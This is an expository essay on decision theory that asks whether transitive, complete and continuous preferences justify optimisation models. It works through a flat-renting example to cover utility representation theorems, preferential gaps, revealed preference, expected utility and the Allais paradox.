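# Do transitive, complete and continuous preferences justify modelling decisions as optimisation?

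## What an optimisation model of decision-making claims

An optimisation model of decision-making describes an agent (a person, a firm, a piece of software) as choosing the available option with the highest value on some scale, which economists call a utility function. Such models are standard in economics and in decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. Their usual defence is the mathematical result that if an agent's preferences are transitive, complete and continuous, some utility function ranks the options exactly as the agent does. These three conditions have precise meanings, which a choice between three flats can illustrate.

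Nora cares about two things in a flat, the rent and the commute, and she has three offers.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute each way |
|---|---|---|
| A | €900 | 50 minutes |
| B | €1,200 | 20 minutes |
| C | €1,250 | 55 minutes |

Nora's preference relation is the list of all pairs of flats in which the first is at least as good as the second for her. This list also determines strict preference and indifference, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Nora strictly prefers one flat to another if the first is at least as good as the second but the second is not at least as good as the first. She is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other. Suppose the list includes the pairs (B, A) and (A, C) but neither pair in reverse, so Nora strictly prefers B to A and A to C.

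Preferences are transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is also at least as good as Z. Nora puts B above A and A above C, so she must also put B above C. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other, so Nora's list must include a comparison of every pair of flats.

Continuity means that a strict preference survives sufficiently small changes in the options. This condition needs options that can differ by small amounts, as rents and commutes can. If Nora strictly prefers B to A, there must be some rise in B's rent, perhaps only a few cents, that leaves her still preferring B. Most people would pass that test. But suppose Nora always takes the shorter commute, however slight the difference, and looks at rent only to break ties. Of two flats twenty minutes from work, she prefers the one at €1,200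 to the one at €1,300. She would switch if the cheaper flat's commute were even a thousandth of a second longer, or any smaller amount, so her preferences are not continuous. This kind of ranking, in which one consideration decides whenever the options differ on it and others only break ties, is called lexical priority. Over all possible rents and commutes, her preferences are transitive and complete, but no utility function represents them.

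With only three flats on offer, continuity is not needed, because completeness and transitivity already guarantee a utility function when the number of options is finite. For the original Nora, we can assign 3 to B, 2 to A and 1 to C, or 100, 10 and −50. Any numbers that keep the order fit the choices equally well. Dean's lecture slides, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, note that choices can reveal that a Kit Kat has higher utility than a bag of crisps, but that it would be pointless to design a test of whether the utility is twice as high.

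That freedom causes trouble when the options involve chance. Suppose the letting agency offers Nora either flat A for certain or a ballot with an even chance of B or C. One way to compare them is to average the utilities of B and C and see whether the result exceeds the utility of A. If the utilities of B, A and C are 3, 2 and 1, the ballot averages 2 and ties with A. If they are 10, 2 and 1, it averages 5.5 and wins. If they are 3, 2.5 and 1, it averages 2 and loses. All three sets of numbers rank the flats identically, so her ranking of the flats doesn't determine whether she should choose the ballot.

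Transitivity, completeness and continuity therefore yield only a utility function. They are not enough to represent Nora as maximising expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. That requires her preferences over lotteries as well as flats, and a further condition, independence, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two she prefers. Many textbooks also use "continuity" for a different condition, on lotteries, for which "Archimedean" is the safer name.

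### From pleasure to preference

The step is easy to skip partly because "utility" once meant something else. Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, and on that view Nora prefers B because B gives her more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) credits Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 with the criticism that made preference the basic notion and utility a way of recording it. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. This weakened support for expected utility, since rankings alone provide no numbers to average. Most economists had accepted expected utility, with reservations, between the 1870s and the 1910s, but by the early 1940s it had few supporters left, according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected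 Utility*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived it in 1944 by deriving the numbers from preferences between lotteries, which did not require measuring pleasure. Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea in 1926. In 1954, Gérard Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over such things as bundles of goods have a continuous utility function. The same year, Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the agent already knows the probabilities, and derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts.

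Paul Samuelson had made a more radical proposal in 1938, to define preference by choice and leave out mental states. Economists have mostly not gone that far, but his proposal changes what completeness requires. If preferring is just choosing, completeness is satisfied automatically, since Nora has to sign for one flat or another. But most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on decision theory. On that view completeness can fail, because Nora may choose a flat without having judged how it compares with the others.

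### Indifference, gaps and the best option

Suppose now that Nora cannot rank A against B. One saves her €300 a month and the other saves her an hour a day. She may be indifferent, which means that each flat is at least as good as the other, or she may have a preferential gap, which means that neither is at least as good as the other.

A small discount distinguishes indifference from a gap. Suppose A's landlord takes €10 off the rent. If Nora was indifferent between A and B, transitivity implies that she now prefers A, because the cheaper A is better than the old A, which was as good as B. If she has a gap, she may prefer the cheaper A to the old A and still be unable to rank either against B. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, sets up the same pattern with saving a human life, winning a sum of money and winning a slightly larger sum. No utility function can reproduce this pattern,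 because the numbers it assigns to A and B are either equal or unequal, and either way they rank the two.

A gap in Nora's preferences does not necessarily mean that she stopped thinking too early. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, describes a man named Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist acts: the total destruction of the historic city of Nineveh, with nobody killed, or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as far as possible and still find neither outcome at least as good as the other. Sen calls this assertive incompleteness and distinguishes it from tentative incompleteness, which more information or reflection would remove. He also denies that the difficulty comes from lacking a common unit of measurement, since someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose a banana over an apple without one.

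If Nora has a gap between A and B, she can at least rule out C, which costs more than either and is further from work. What she should do beyond that depends on the distinction between optimal and maximal options, which people blur in ordinary talk of "the best option". An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Here A and B are both maximal, but neither is optimal. Every optimal option is maximal, and when preferences are complete and transitive, every maximal option is also optimal, so an optimisation model does not need the distinction.

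Sen holds that a maximal option is good enough for reasoned choice, and I see little in the flats example that counts against this. Nora can take A or B, and if she waits for proof that one of them is best, she could end up with nowhere to live.

Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people often have to choose whether or not they have finished judging their options. In his retelling of Buridan's ass, the animal starves between two haystacks because it cannot work out which is better, although either would have saved it.

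The distinction also limits what an observer can learn from Nora's choices. Suppose she would take A on some days and B on others. An observer who assumes completeness will conclude that she is indifferent, and will predict that taking €10 off A's rent makes her choose A every time. If her preferences instead have a gap between A and B, she may still take B on some days.

### Three claims behind the word "justify"

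Someone who uses the three conditions to justify an optimisation model may be defending any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that one can describe the agent's choices as maximising something. Dean's slides use two tests for this. If the agent chooses an option from a large menu, they must also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. And if they would accept either of two options from a small menu, they must still accept both or neither when options are added. With finitely many options, choices pass both tests exactly when some utility function accounts for them. If Nora takes only B when all three flats are available, but only A once C has gone, no utility function over the flats accounts for her choices.

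Passing the tests shows nothing about how Nora thinks, and real choices can depend on how the options are described, which leaves no single preference to test. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, report an experiment in which patients, graduate students and physicians imagined having lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Among those who saw the figures as death rates, 61% preferred the treatment with no immediate deaths but worse five-year survival, compared with 37% of those who saw the same figures as survival rates. A utility function over the treatments themselves can't represent that difference, because it gives each treatment the same value under either description.

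A second claim is that a rational agent ought to choose as the model describes. Survey results cannot settle this, since people may be making mistakes. Defending the claim requires showing that rationality demands each condition, so that breaking it is an error by the agent's own standards or by standards the agent has reason to accept. If the case for any one condition is weak, so is the case for the claim. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs the judgements a person has but does not require a judgement about every pair of options. If they are right, Nora may lack a utility function without being irrational. Even showing that rationality demands every condition would not settle her method of choosing. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* presents expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself, and on this view rational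 agents need only act as if they maximised it.

The remaining, practical claim is that we should advise people, or build agents, to choose by maximising a utility function. Supporting it requires evidence that they then decide better than they would by other means. Bell and his co-authors give an example of such advice. A Mr Johnson cannot decide between two very different alternatives, A and C. His adviser invents a third, B, such that Johnson comfortably prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity he should prefer A to C. Bell and his co-authors warn that the adviser may have talked Johnson into a preference he does not have, and suggest also trying an invented alternative that would favour C.

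Although they were committed to expected utility as an aid to decision, they acknowledged that they could cite no trial in which randomly chosen people trained in it did better than a control group. They also allowed that if a person's objective is too complicated to write down, advice to search until something is good enough may work better than advice to maximise. A designer of artificial agents has a similar problem. Even if a well-behaved agent would have some utility function, the designer has to be able to specify a suitable one, and an agent that maximises it has to behave better than one designed differently.

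Bell and colleagues judge descriptive models by their fit with observed choices, normative models by whether they offer an acceptable ideal of rational choice, and prescriptive models by whether they help people decide. A model can fail one of these tests without failing the others. If Nora's preferences are cyclic, that is evidence against the model as a description of her choices, but not as an ideal of rational choice, and it gives an adviser a reason to help her.

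Philosophers dispute whether any one version of the theory could guide action, assess it and explain it at once. José Luis Bermúdez argues that none can in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, which Buchak (2009) reviews under the same title. Part of his argument depends on what preference means. If it means choice, the theory can be used to guide Nora towards consistency, but it cannot explain her choices, because her preferences are just those choices. If utility instead measures how good the options really are, the theory can assess her choices but cannot guide them, because she has no access to what is good except through her own beliefs. Buchak finds this mostly convincing, but she resists his further conclusion that the theory therefore fails in every role, because a standard for assessing a decision may include facts that the person deciding could not have used.

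Her reply allows people to use different versions of the theory for different purposes, but not to switch between them within an argument. Anyone who secures completeness by defining preference as choice cannot then say that Nora took the flat because she preferred it.

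## Building a utility function from the three conditions

With finitely many options, counting is enough to produce a utility function. Each option gets one point for every option it is at least as good as, including itself. If Nora receives a fourth offer, flat D, which she finds exactly as good as A, she ranks B first, A and D tied for second, and C last.

| Flat | Flats it is at least as good as | Score |
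|---|---|---|
| B | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| A | A, C, D | 3 |
| D | A, C, D | 3 |
| C | C | 1 |

The scores match her ranking, as they would for any complete and transitive preferences. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so X gets at least as many points as Y. If X is not at least as good as Y, then by completeness Y is strictly better. Y then gets every point that X gets, plus a point for itself that X does not get, so Y's score is higher.

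If preferences are incomplete or intransitive, the count can misrepresent them. Suppose Nora is choosing among only A, B and C, and prefers both A and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and B. A and B each score 2, as if she were indifferent between them. If she instead strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all three flats score 2. No other scoring system would help, because two numbers are always either equal or unequal in a definite order, and that order is transitive. Completeness and transitivity are therefore necessary for a utility function, and they are also sufficient when the number of options is finite.

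Counting doesn't work for an infinite list, where an option may be at least as good as infinitely many others. We can instead put the options in any order and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. An option's score is the total weight of the options it is at least as good as, which never exceeds 1. The earlier proof still works, since a strictly better option's score includes every weight in the worse option's score, plus its own. Rubinstein (2006), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, proves the same result by taking the options one at a time and giving each a number between those of the worse and better options already numbered. This is always possible because there is another number between any two different numbers.

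Both methods need a countable set of options, meaning one that can be listed as first, second, third and so on without leaving any out. Neither method needs continuity, so even lexical priority has a utility function when the options are countable. Suppose agencies quote commutes in whole seconds and rents in whole cents, and no rent reaches €100,000. Nora's lexical ranking, with commute first, then amounts to minimising the rent in cents plus 10,000,000 times the commute in seconds, because this makes one second outweigh any possible difference in rent.

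### Debreu's theorem and the reference options

If rents and commutes can take any value, we can't put all the flats in a list. But we can list the flats whose rent and commute are both ratios of whole numbers, and every flat has some of these as close to it as we like. We use these as reference flats, give each one a weight as before, and score every flat by the total weight of the reference flats it is at least as good as.

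This score is a utility function if, whenever Nora strictly prefers Y to X, some reference flat lies strictly between them in her ranking, because that flat's weight then counts towards Y's score but not X's. Rubinstein uses continuity to show, in two steps, that such a flat exists.

The first step shows that some flat, reference or not, lies strictly between X and Y in Nora's ranking. Suppose there is no such flat on the straight line from Y to X, along which rent and commute change steadily. Then the midpoint must be either at least as good as Y or no better than X. If it is at least as good as Y, it replaces Y as one end of the line; otherwise it replaces X. Repeating this halving brings the two ends together at a single flat. By continuity, that flat is both at least as good as Y and no better than X, which is impossible when Y is strictly better than X. So some flat Z lies strictly between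 them. For the second step, continuity implies that every flat close enough to Z also lies between X and Y, and one of those is a reference flat.

The resulting score jumps each time a flat overtakes a reference flat in the ranking. Debreu proved that there is also a utility function without jumps. *Topologies for the Continuous Representability of All Continuous Total Preorders* (Bosi and Zuanon, 2020) attributes this last step to his "open gap lemma", which guarantees that if continuous preferences have a utility function, they also have a continuous one.

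*Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) states the theorem for a separable metric space. In such a space, options have a measure of distance between them, and some countable set of reference options comes arbitrarily close to every option. The usual summary, that transitive, complete and continuous preferences have a utility function, omits this assumption. Separability holds for flats described by rent and commute, and for any other options described by a fixed, finite number of measurements. But it can fail for richer sets of options, such as endless income streams when the distance between two streams is their largest difference in any year. Bosi and Zuanon cite a theorem of Estévez and Hervés that every non-separable metric space has a complete, transitive and continuous preference relation with no utility function.

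Dean also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for complete and transitive preferences to have a utility function. There must be a countable set of options that contains, whenever Y is strictly preferred to X, an option no better than Y and no worse than X. Continuity is one way to ensure that such a set exists. Dean prefers to work with continuity because the necessary and sufficient condition is untestable and has little intuitive appeal.

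### Why lexical priority has no utility function

Lexical priority over a continuum is the standard example in which no countable set of reference options is enough. Let each option be a pair (a, b) of real numbers between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the option with the higher a, and compares b only when the values of a are equal. For Nora, a might measure how short the commute is and b how low the rent is. Rubinstein proves by contradiction that no utility function represents these preferences.

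Suppose a utility function u represented these preferences. For any value of a, the agent strictly prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0), so u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0). We can call the interval between these two numbers the interval of a. If a′ is larger than a, the agent strictly prefers (a′, 0) to (a, 1), because the first number decides. Hence u(a′, 0) is greater than u(a, 1), so the interval of a′ lies entirely above the interval of a, and no two of these intervals overlap.

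Every interval contains a fraction, so we can pick one from each. Since the intervals do not overlap, different values of a receive different fractions. This is impossible because the fractions are countable and the numbers between 0 and 1 are not, so the function u cannot exist.

The second consideration hardly matters to the argument. In Dean's version it takes only two values, as if Nora ranked flats by commute and broke ties by whether they had a balcony. The difficulty arises because commutes vary continuously and, for every commute time, there are flats that only the tie-breaker can separate. Rounding commutes to whole seconds removes the difficulty, even if the tie-breaker is rent and rents vary continuously. The proof doesn't show whether such priorities are reasonable.

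### When a best option exists

A utility function does not guarantee that a best option exists. If someone prefers larger numbers, the number itself serves as a continuous utility function. But if they must choose a number below 1, they have no best choice, because whichever number they pick, even 0.999, there is a larger one still below 1.

Continuity guarantees a best option when the set on offer is closed and bounded. A bounded set does not stretch to infinity, and a closed set includes its own edges, as the numbers up to and including 1 do. (This holds for options described by finitely many measurements; more general sets must be compact.) The proof needs no utility function. If a closed and bounded set of flats had no best flat for Nora, then for every flat X in the set there would be a strictly better one, Y. By continuity, Y would also be better than every flat close enough to X, so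 the flats worse than Y would form an open region around X. These regions would together cover the set, and when open regions cover a closed and bounded set, finitely many of them are always enough. Every flat in the set would therefore be worse than some flat on a finite list of Ys. This is impossible, because the best flat on the list is in the set and is not worse than any flat on the list.

The set must be both closed and bounded to guarantee a best option. Someone who prefers larger numbers has no best option among the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, which are bounded but not closed, or among all the numbers from 0 upwards, which are closed but not bounded. Continuity matters as well. Someone choosing from 0 to 1 inclusive, who prefers larger numbers but ranks 1 last, has a utility function but no best option.

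With lexical priorities, by contrast, Nora always has a best flat in a closed and bounded set, even though she has no utility function over the continuum. She can find the flats with the shortest commute and then take the cheapest of them. If "optimisation" means choosing an option at least as good as every other, it does not require a utility function. A utility function adds a single number to maximise, and with it the tools of calculus.

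### Why differences in utility mean nothing yet

If U is a utility function and f is any strictly increasing function, meaning that larger inputs always give larger outputs, then f(U) represents the same preferences as U. This is because f(U(X)) is at least f(U(Y)) exactly when U(X) is at least U(Y), which holds exactly when X is at least as good as Y. Conversely, any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only by such a transformation.

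The sizes of the differences between Nora's scores mean little. Her scores were 4 for B, 3 for A and D, and 1 for C, so the step from C to A, worth 2 points, looks bigger than the step from A to B, worth 1. Cubing the scores gives 64, 27 and 1, which makes the step from A to B the bigger one, at 37 against 26. Because the scores come from counting flats, the differences also depend on which flats are listed. If the agency lists ten more flats that Nora ranks between C and A, A's lead over C grows from 2 points to 12, even though neither the two flats nor her preferences have changed.

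So the three conditions do not support the claim that Nora would gain more by moving from C to A than from A to B, or that each further minute off her commute is worth less to her than the last. Rubinstein notes that a utility function can carry more meaning when it comes before the preference. For example, if someone prefers taller basketball players, height in centimetres represents the preference and is also a real measurement.

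### Doing without some of the conditions

Preferences can have a utility function without being continuous, even over a continuum of options. Suppose Nora cares only whether her commute is at most thirty minutes. She strictly prefers a flat exactly thirty minutes away to one forty minutes away, but she would be indifferent between them if the nearer flat were even slightly further away. Her preferences are therefore discontinuous, yet a utility function that assigns 1 to flats within the limit and 0 to the rest represents them.

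Her preferences still satisfy half of continuity: if one flat is strictly worse than another, any small enough change to the worse flat leaves it worse. Dean presents Trout Rader's theorem that this half is enough for a utility function to exist on a separable metric space. The proof that a best option exists also used only this half. So someone who wants a utility function and a best option, and doesn't mind if the function jumps, can assume less than Debreu did.

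A utility function requires transitive and complete preferences, but an agent can have a reasonable option to choose without them. If there are finitely many options, it is enough that the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles. Suppose the agent starts with any option and keeps moving to one it strictly prefers for as long as it can. Without cycles, it never returns to an earlier option, so it must eventually reach a maximal option, meaning one to which it strictly prefers no other. This argument still holds if the agent has preferential gaps, or if it cannot tell neighbouring options apart and is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z but strictly prefers X to Z.

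Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that consumers can have well-defined demands even if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, provided that their preferences are continuous and convex. Convexity here means that if two bundles of goods are both better than X, so is any blend of the two. Shafer (1974), in *The Nontransitive Consumer*, showed that a continuous numerical function can represent a class of non-transitive preferences, so that the consumer's demand solves a constrained maximisation problem. His function compares two bundles at a time, whereas a utility function gives each bundle its own number.

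A small example makes this less mysterious. A consumer divides a budget between coffee, tea and juice, and prefers all coffee to all tea, all tea to all juice, and all juice to all coffee. Write the shares in one bundle as c, t and j and those in another as c′, t′ and j′. Let the consumer prefer the first bundle whenever

(ct′ − tc′) + (tj′ − jt′) + (jc′ − cj′)

is greater than zero. This formula reproduces the circle. But a bundle split equally between the three drinks scores exactly zero against every other bundle, so nothing beats it, and it is the consumer's best choice. The escape depends on blending. A consumer who had to buy only one drink would have no maximal option, and Nora, who cannot rent a third of each of three flats, would be in the same position.

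Andreu Mas-Colell extended the approach to whole markets in 1974. Without assuming completeness or transitivity, he proved that a competitive equilibrium exists, meaning a set of prices at which supply meets demand and nobody can afford anything they prefer to what they have. Earlier economists, including Robert Aumann, had dropped completeness, but often by assuming infinitely many agents, according to HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences*. Mas-Colell's proof did not need that assumption. Convexity is harder to give up. The 2025 paper *Equilibrium with non-convex preferences* finds that without it, whether an equilibrium exists depends on how preferences and initial holdings combine.

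These results weaken one practical argument for the three conditions, that economics could not proceed without them, but they do not restore a single utility function. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) explains that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences instead. One option is then at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high a value.

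It is also not always possible to give up one condition while keeping the others. *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (Khan and Uyanık, 2018) studies connected sets, which cannot be split into two separate open pieces. All combinations of rent and commute within a given range form such a set. David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that on a connected set, transitive and continuous preferences that include at least one strict preference must be complete. His version of continuity requires strict preferences to hold under small enough changes to the options and weak preferences to hold in the limit.

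It follows that if Nora has a preferential gap anywhere among those flats, she must also violate transitivity or continuity. Suppose she ranks one flat at least as high as another only when it is no more expensive and no further from work. Her preferences are transitive, but there are many pairs of flats she can't rank. She strictly prefers the cheaper of two flats with the same commute, but if its commute were a millisecond longer, she could no longer rank the two, so continuity fails. Khan and Uyanık use such results to dispute the common view that continuity is a harmless technicality. They seem right, because someone defending completeness could otherwise assume it indirectly by assuming continuity, which attracts far less scrutiny.

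### Recovering preferences from choices

So far the construction has started from Nora's preferences, but an observer who sees only her choices has to recover those preferences first. Dean's two tests for choices from finite menus are called property alpha and property beta. Under property alpha, an accepted option is still accepted when other options are removed from the menu. Under property beta, if two options are accepted together, they are still either both accepted or both rejected when options are added. Together, the two properties are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference, the condition that if Nora accepts X from a menu that contains Y, then whenever she accepts Y from a menu that contains X, she accepts X too.

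The observer counts X as at least as good as Y if Nora accepts X when only those two are available. This relation is complete because she accepts something from every pair. To show that it is transitive, suppose she accepts X from the pair X and Y, and Y from the pair Y and Z, and is then offered all three.

- If she accepts Z, then by alpha she also accepts Z from the pair Y and Z. She accepts Y from that pair as well, so by beta she accepts Y from the three.
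- If she accepts Y, the same reasoning with the pair X and Y shows that she accepts X from the three.

She must accept something, so in every case she accepts X from the three. By alpha she then accepts X from the pair X and Z, as transitivity requires. A similar argument shows that from any larger menu she accepts exactly the options that are at least as good as all the others. If there are finitely many options, we can then turn the recovered relation into a utility function by assigning each option the number of options it is at least as good as.

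When choices violate the weak axiom, the violation alone is not enough to identify what went wrong. Schenone (2023) therefore splits the axiom into two conditions. One ensures that the preference relation inferred from the choices is complete and transitive, and the other ensures that this relation explains the choices.

The recovery also needs a lot of data. Ten flats make 1,023 menus, and the proof uses the 165 that contain two or three flats. Choices from pairs alone are not enough. Dean describes someone who chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. These choices satisfy alpha and beta trivially, because none of the menus contains another, but no transitive preferences can explain them. For incomplete data he uses a stronger test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which rules out any chain of choices that leads from X to Y when another choice shows that Y is strictly better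 than X.

Alpha and beta concern every flat Nora would accept, but an observer sees only the one she signs for. If the observer allows for indifference, any choices fit the hypothesis that she is indifferent between all the flats. For purchases at different prices, economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that near any bundle there is another the consumer would like better. A finite record of purchases can then contradict the hypothesis that the consumer optimises, but it cannot show that her preferences are discontinuous. By a theorem of Sydney Afriat, which Dean reports, if transitive and complete preferences that satisfy this assumption can account for the record, so can a continuous utility function.

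The observer must also decide what counts as the same option. In an example that Rubinstein takes from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak tartare, but steak tartare when it also offers frog legs. This breaks property alpha. The diner may have taken the frog legs as a sign of an expert chef, whom they would trust with raw beef. If so, steak tartare from an expert and from a novice are different options, and the choices are consistent. But if the observer treated every dish as a new option whenever the menu changed, no choices could contradict the claim that the diner maximises utility.

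## Adding risk: the further condition behind expected utility

Nora ranked her flats B, A, C, but that ranking did not determine whether she should take A for certain or enter a ballot with an even chance of B or C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved this by starting from her preferences between ballots as well as flats. If those preferences meet four conditions, her answers to a few simple questions are enough to work out how she ranks every other ballot.

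A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. Getting flat A for certain is a lottery that gives A a probability of 1. A mixture is a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. Suppose one ballot gives Nora a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of A, while a second gives her a 20% chance of B, 30% of A and 50% of C. If she has a 60% chance of entering the first ballot and a 40% chance of entering the second, her overall chance of B is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. Her chances of A and C are 30% and 20%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat this two-stage arrangement as the same option as a single draw with those odds, which excludes anyone who enjoys or dreads the suspense of an extra round.

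Completeness and transitivity now apply to lotteries, of which there are infinitely many even with three flats. The other two conditions concern mixtures.

The Archimedean condition requires that if an agent strictly prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture of them is worse. So Nora, who prefers B to A and A to C, would give up A for a ballot between B and C if the chance of C were small enough, and would keep A if the chance of B were small enough. Anyone who gives an outcome infinite weight violates the condition. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead requires some mixture of L and N to be exactly as good as M. Given the other conditions, the two versions are equivalent.

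Independence requires that L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L and N is at least as good as a mixture of M and N in the same proportion. This must hold for every third lottery N and every proportion that leaves L and M some chance. Suppose Nora tells the agency whether she wants A or B, and the agency then tosses a coin. On heads she gets the flat she asked for, and on tails she gets C whatever she asked for. Since she prefers B to A, independence requires her to ask for B. This seems sensible, because her request makes no difference on tails and gets her the flat she prefers on heads.

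The same rule would be silly for things people consume together. Someone can prefer red wine to white and still want white with fish. But Nora will never live in B and C at once, so it is harder to see how the chance of C could affect whether she wants A or B.

### Measuring utility with lotteries

We start by giving the best outcome, B, a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0. We then offer Nora a choice between A for certain and a ballot with some chance of B and otherwise C. She takes the ballot when the chance of B is 90% and takes A when it is 30%. We narrow the range until we find a chance, say 60%, at which she finds the ballot exactly as good as A. The utility of A is then 0.6.

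The conditions guarantee that there is exactly one such number. By independence, diluting a lottery with something worse always makes it worse. A ballot with a 50% chance of B is a ballot with a 70% chance of B diluted with C, so Nora must prefer the 70% ballot. In the same way, she must prefer any ballot to one with a lower chance of B. So as the chance of B rises, her preference can switch from A to the ballot only once. The Archimedean condition ensures that she is indifferent at the switching point. If she strictly preferred the ballot there, she would still prefer it after a small enough dilution with C, so she would have switched earlier. If she strictly preferred A, she would still prefer it after a slight increase in the chance of B, so she would not have switched yet.

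A ballot with an even chance of B or C has an expected utility of 0.5, less than A's 0.6, so Nora should take A.

Now suppose the agency offers her two more complicated ballots.

| Ballot | Chance of B | Chance of A | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Blue | 55% | 15% | 30% |

Nora finds A exactly as good as a ballot with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of C. By independence, we can replace A with that ballot wherever A appears, and the result will be exactly as good. The red ballot becomes a 62% chance of B (20% plus 60% of 70%) and a 38% chance of C. The blue ballot becomes a 64% chance of B and a 36% chance of C. Both now involve only B and C, so Nora should choose blue, which gives her the better chance of B.

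Averaging utilities gives the same numbers: 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.62. However many outcomes a lottery has, its expected utility on this scale is the chance of the best outcome in an equally good lottery between the best outcome and the worst.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem generalises this procedure. For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences over all lotteries are complete, transitive, Archimedean and independent if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes.

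The utility function is also much less arbitrary than before. A is exactly as good as a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of C, so in any assignment of numbers that ranks every ballot correctly by its average, A's number must be 0.6 times B's plus 0.4 times C's. If we choose 5 for B and 1 for C, A must get 3.4. We can choose only the zero point and the unit, much as we choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

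Comparisons between differences therefore no longer depend on the scale. The step from C to A is one and a half times the step from A to B, whichever permitted numbers we use. Cubing the utilities was harmless when only the ranking of flats mattered, but now it would lower A to 0.216 and leave the even ballot between B and C at 0.5, so Nora would wrongly appear to prefer the ballot to A.

These differences record which risks Nora will accept. Decision theorists disagree about whether they also measure how strongly she wants each flat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), some take utility to be a real psychological quantity, while others treat it only as a convenient record of preferences. Either way, the numbers can't be compared between people. A friend of Nora's who is also indifferent at 60% may want B much more than she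 does.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean 4, covering both the existence of the utility function and its uniqueness up to a zero point and a unit. The proofs use the same construction, with the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. But a proof checker only establishes that a conclusion follows from the conditions as typed, and Li's printed version of the Archimedean condition is too strong. Whenever p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r, it requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than q. If q is p itself, some mixture of p with the worse lottery r must be strictly better than p, which independence rules out. As printed, Li's conditions can therefore be met only by an agent indifferent between all lotteries. Applying the condition only when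 p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r fixes the problem, and is all the standard proof needs.

### An agent with three of the conditions

The French economist Maurice Allais published a problem in 1953 that shows why independence has to be a separate condition. In one common version, you first choose between these options:

- a million dollars for certain;
- an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing.

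You then face a separate choice:

- an 11% chance of a million, and otherwise nothing;
- a 10% chance of five million, and otherwise nothing.

Buchak says in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that most people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second. In the first, they reason that a small risk of getting nothing is not worth taking when they could have a million for sure. In the second, they will probably get nothing whichever they choose, so they see little difference between a 10% and an 11% chance and go for the larger prize.

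No expected utility maximiser can choose this way. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Preferring the certain million means that

u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring the 10% chance of five million means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

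and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are.

Yet an agent can choose this way and have complete, transitive and continuous preferences. For example, an agent might assign a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to winning one million and 1.5 to winning five million. To value a lottery, it starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each further step up in utility, multiplied by the square of the probability of an outcome at least that good.

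| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain million | 1 | 1 |
| 89% million, 10% five million | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 | 0.9851 |
| 11% million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| 10% five million | 0.10² × 1.5 | 0.0150 |

The agent takes the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second. Its preferences are complete and transitive because it ranks lotteries by a single numerical value. They are continuous and satisfy the Archimedean condition because that value changes smoothly with the probabilities. The agent is an optimiser, since it always picks the lottery with the highest value. But it does not maximise expected utility, because no utilities for the three outcomes would make each lottery's value their probability-weighted average.

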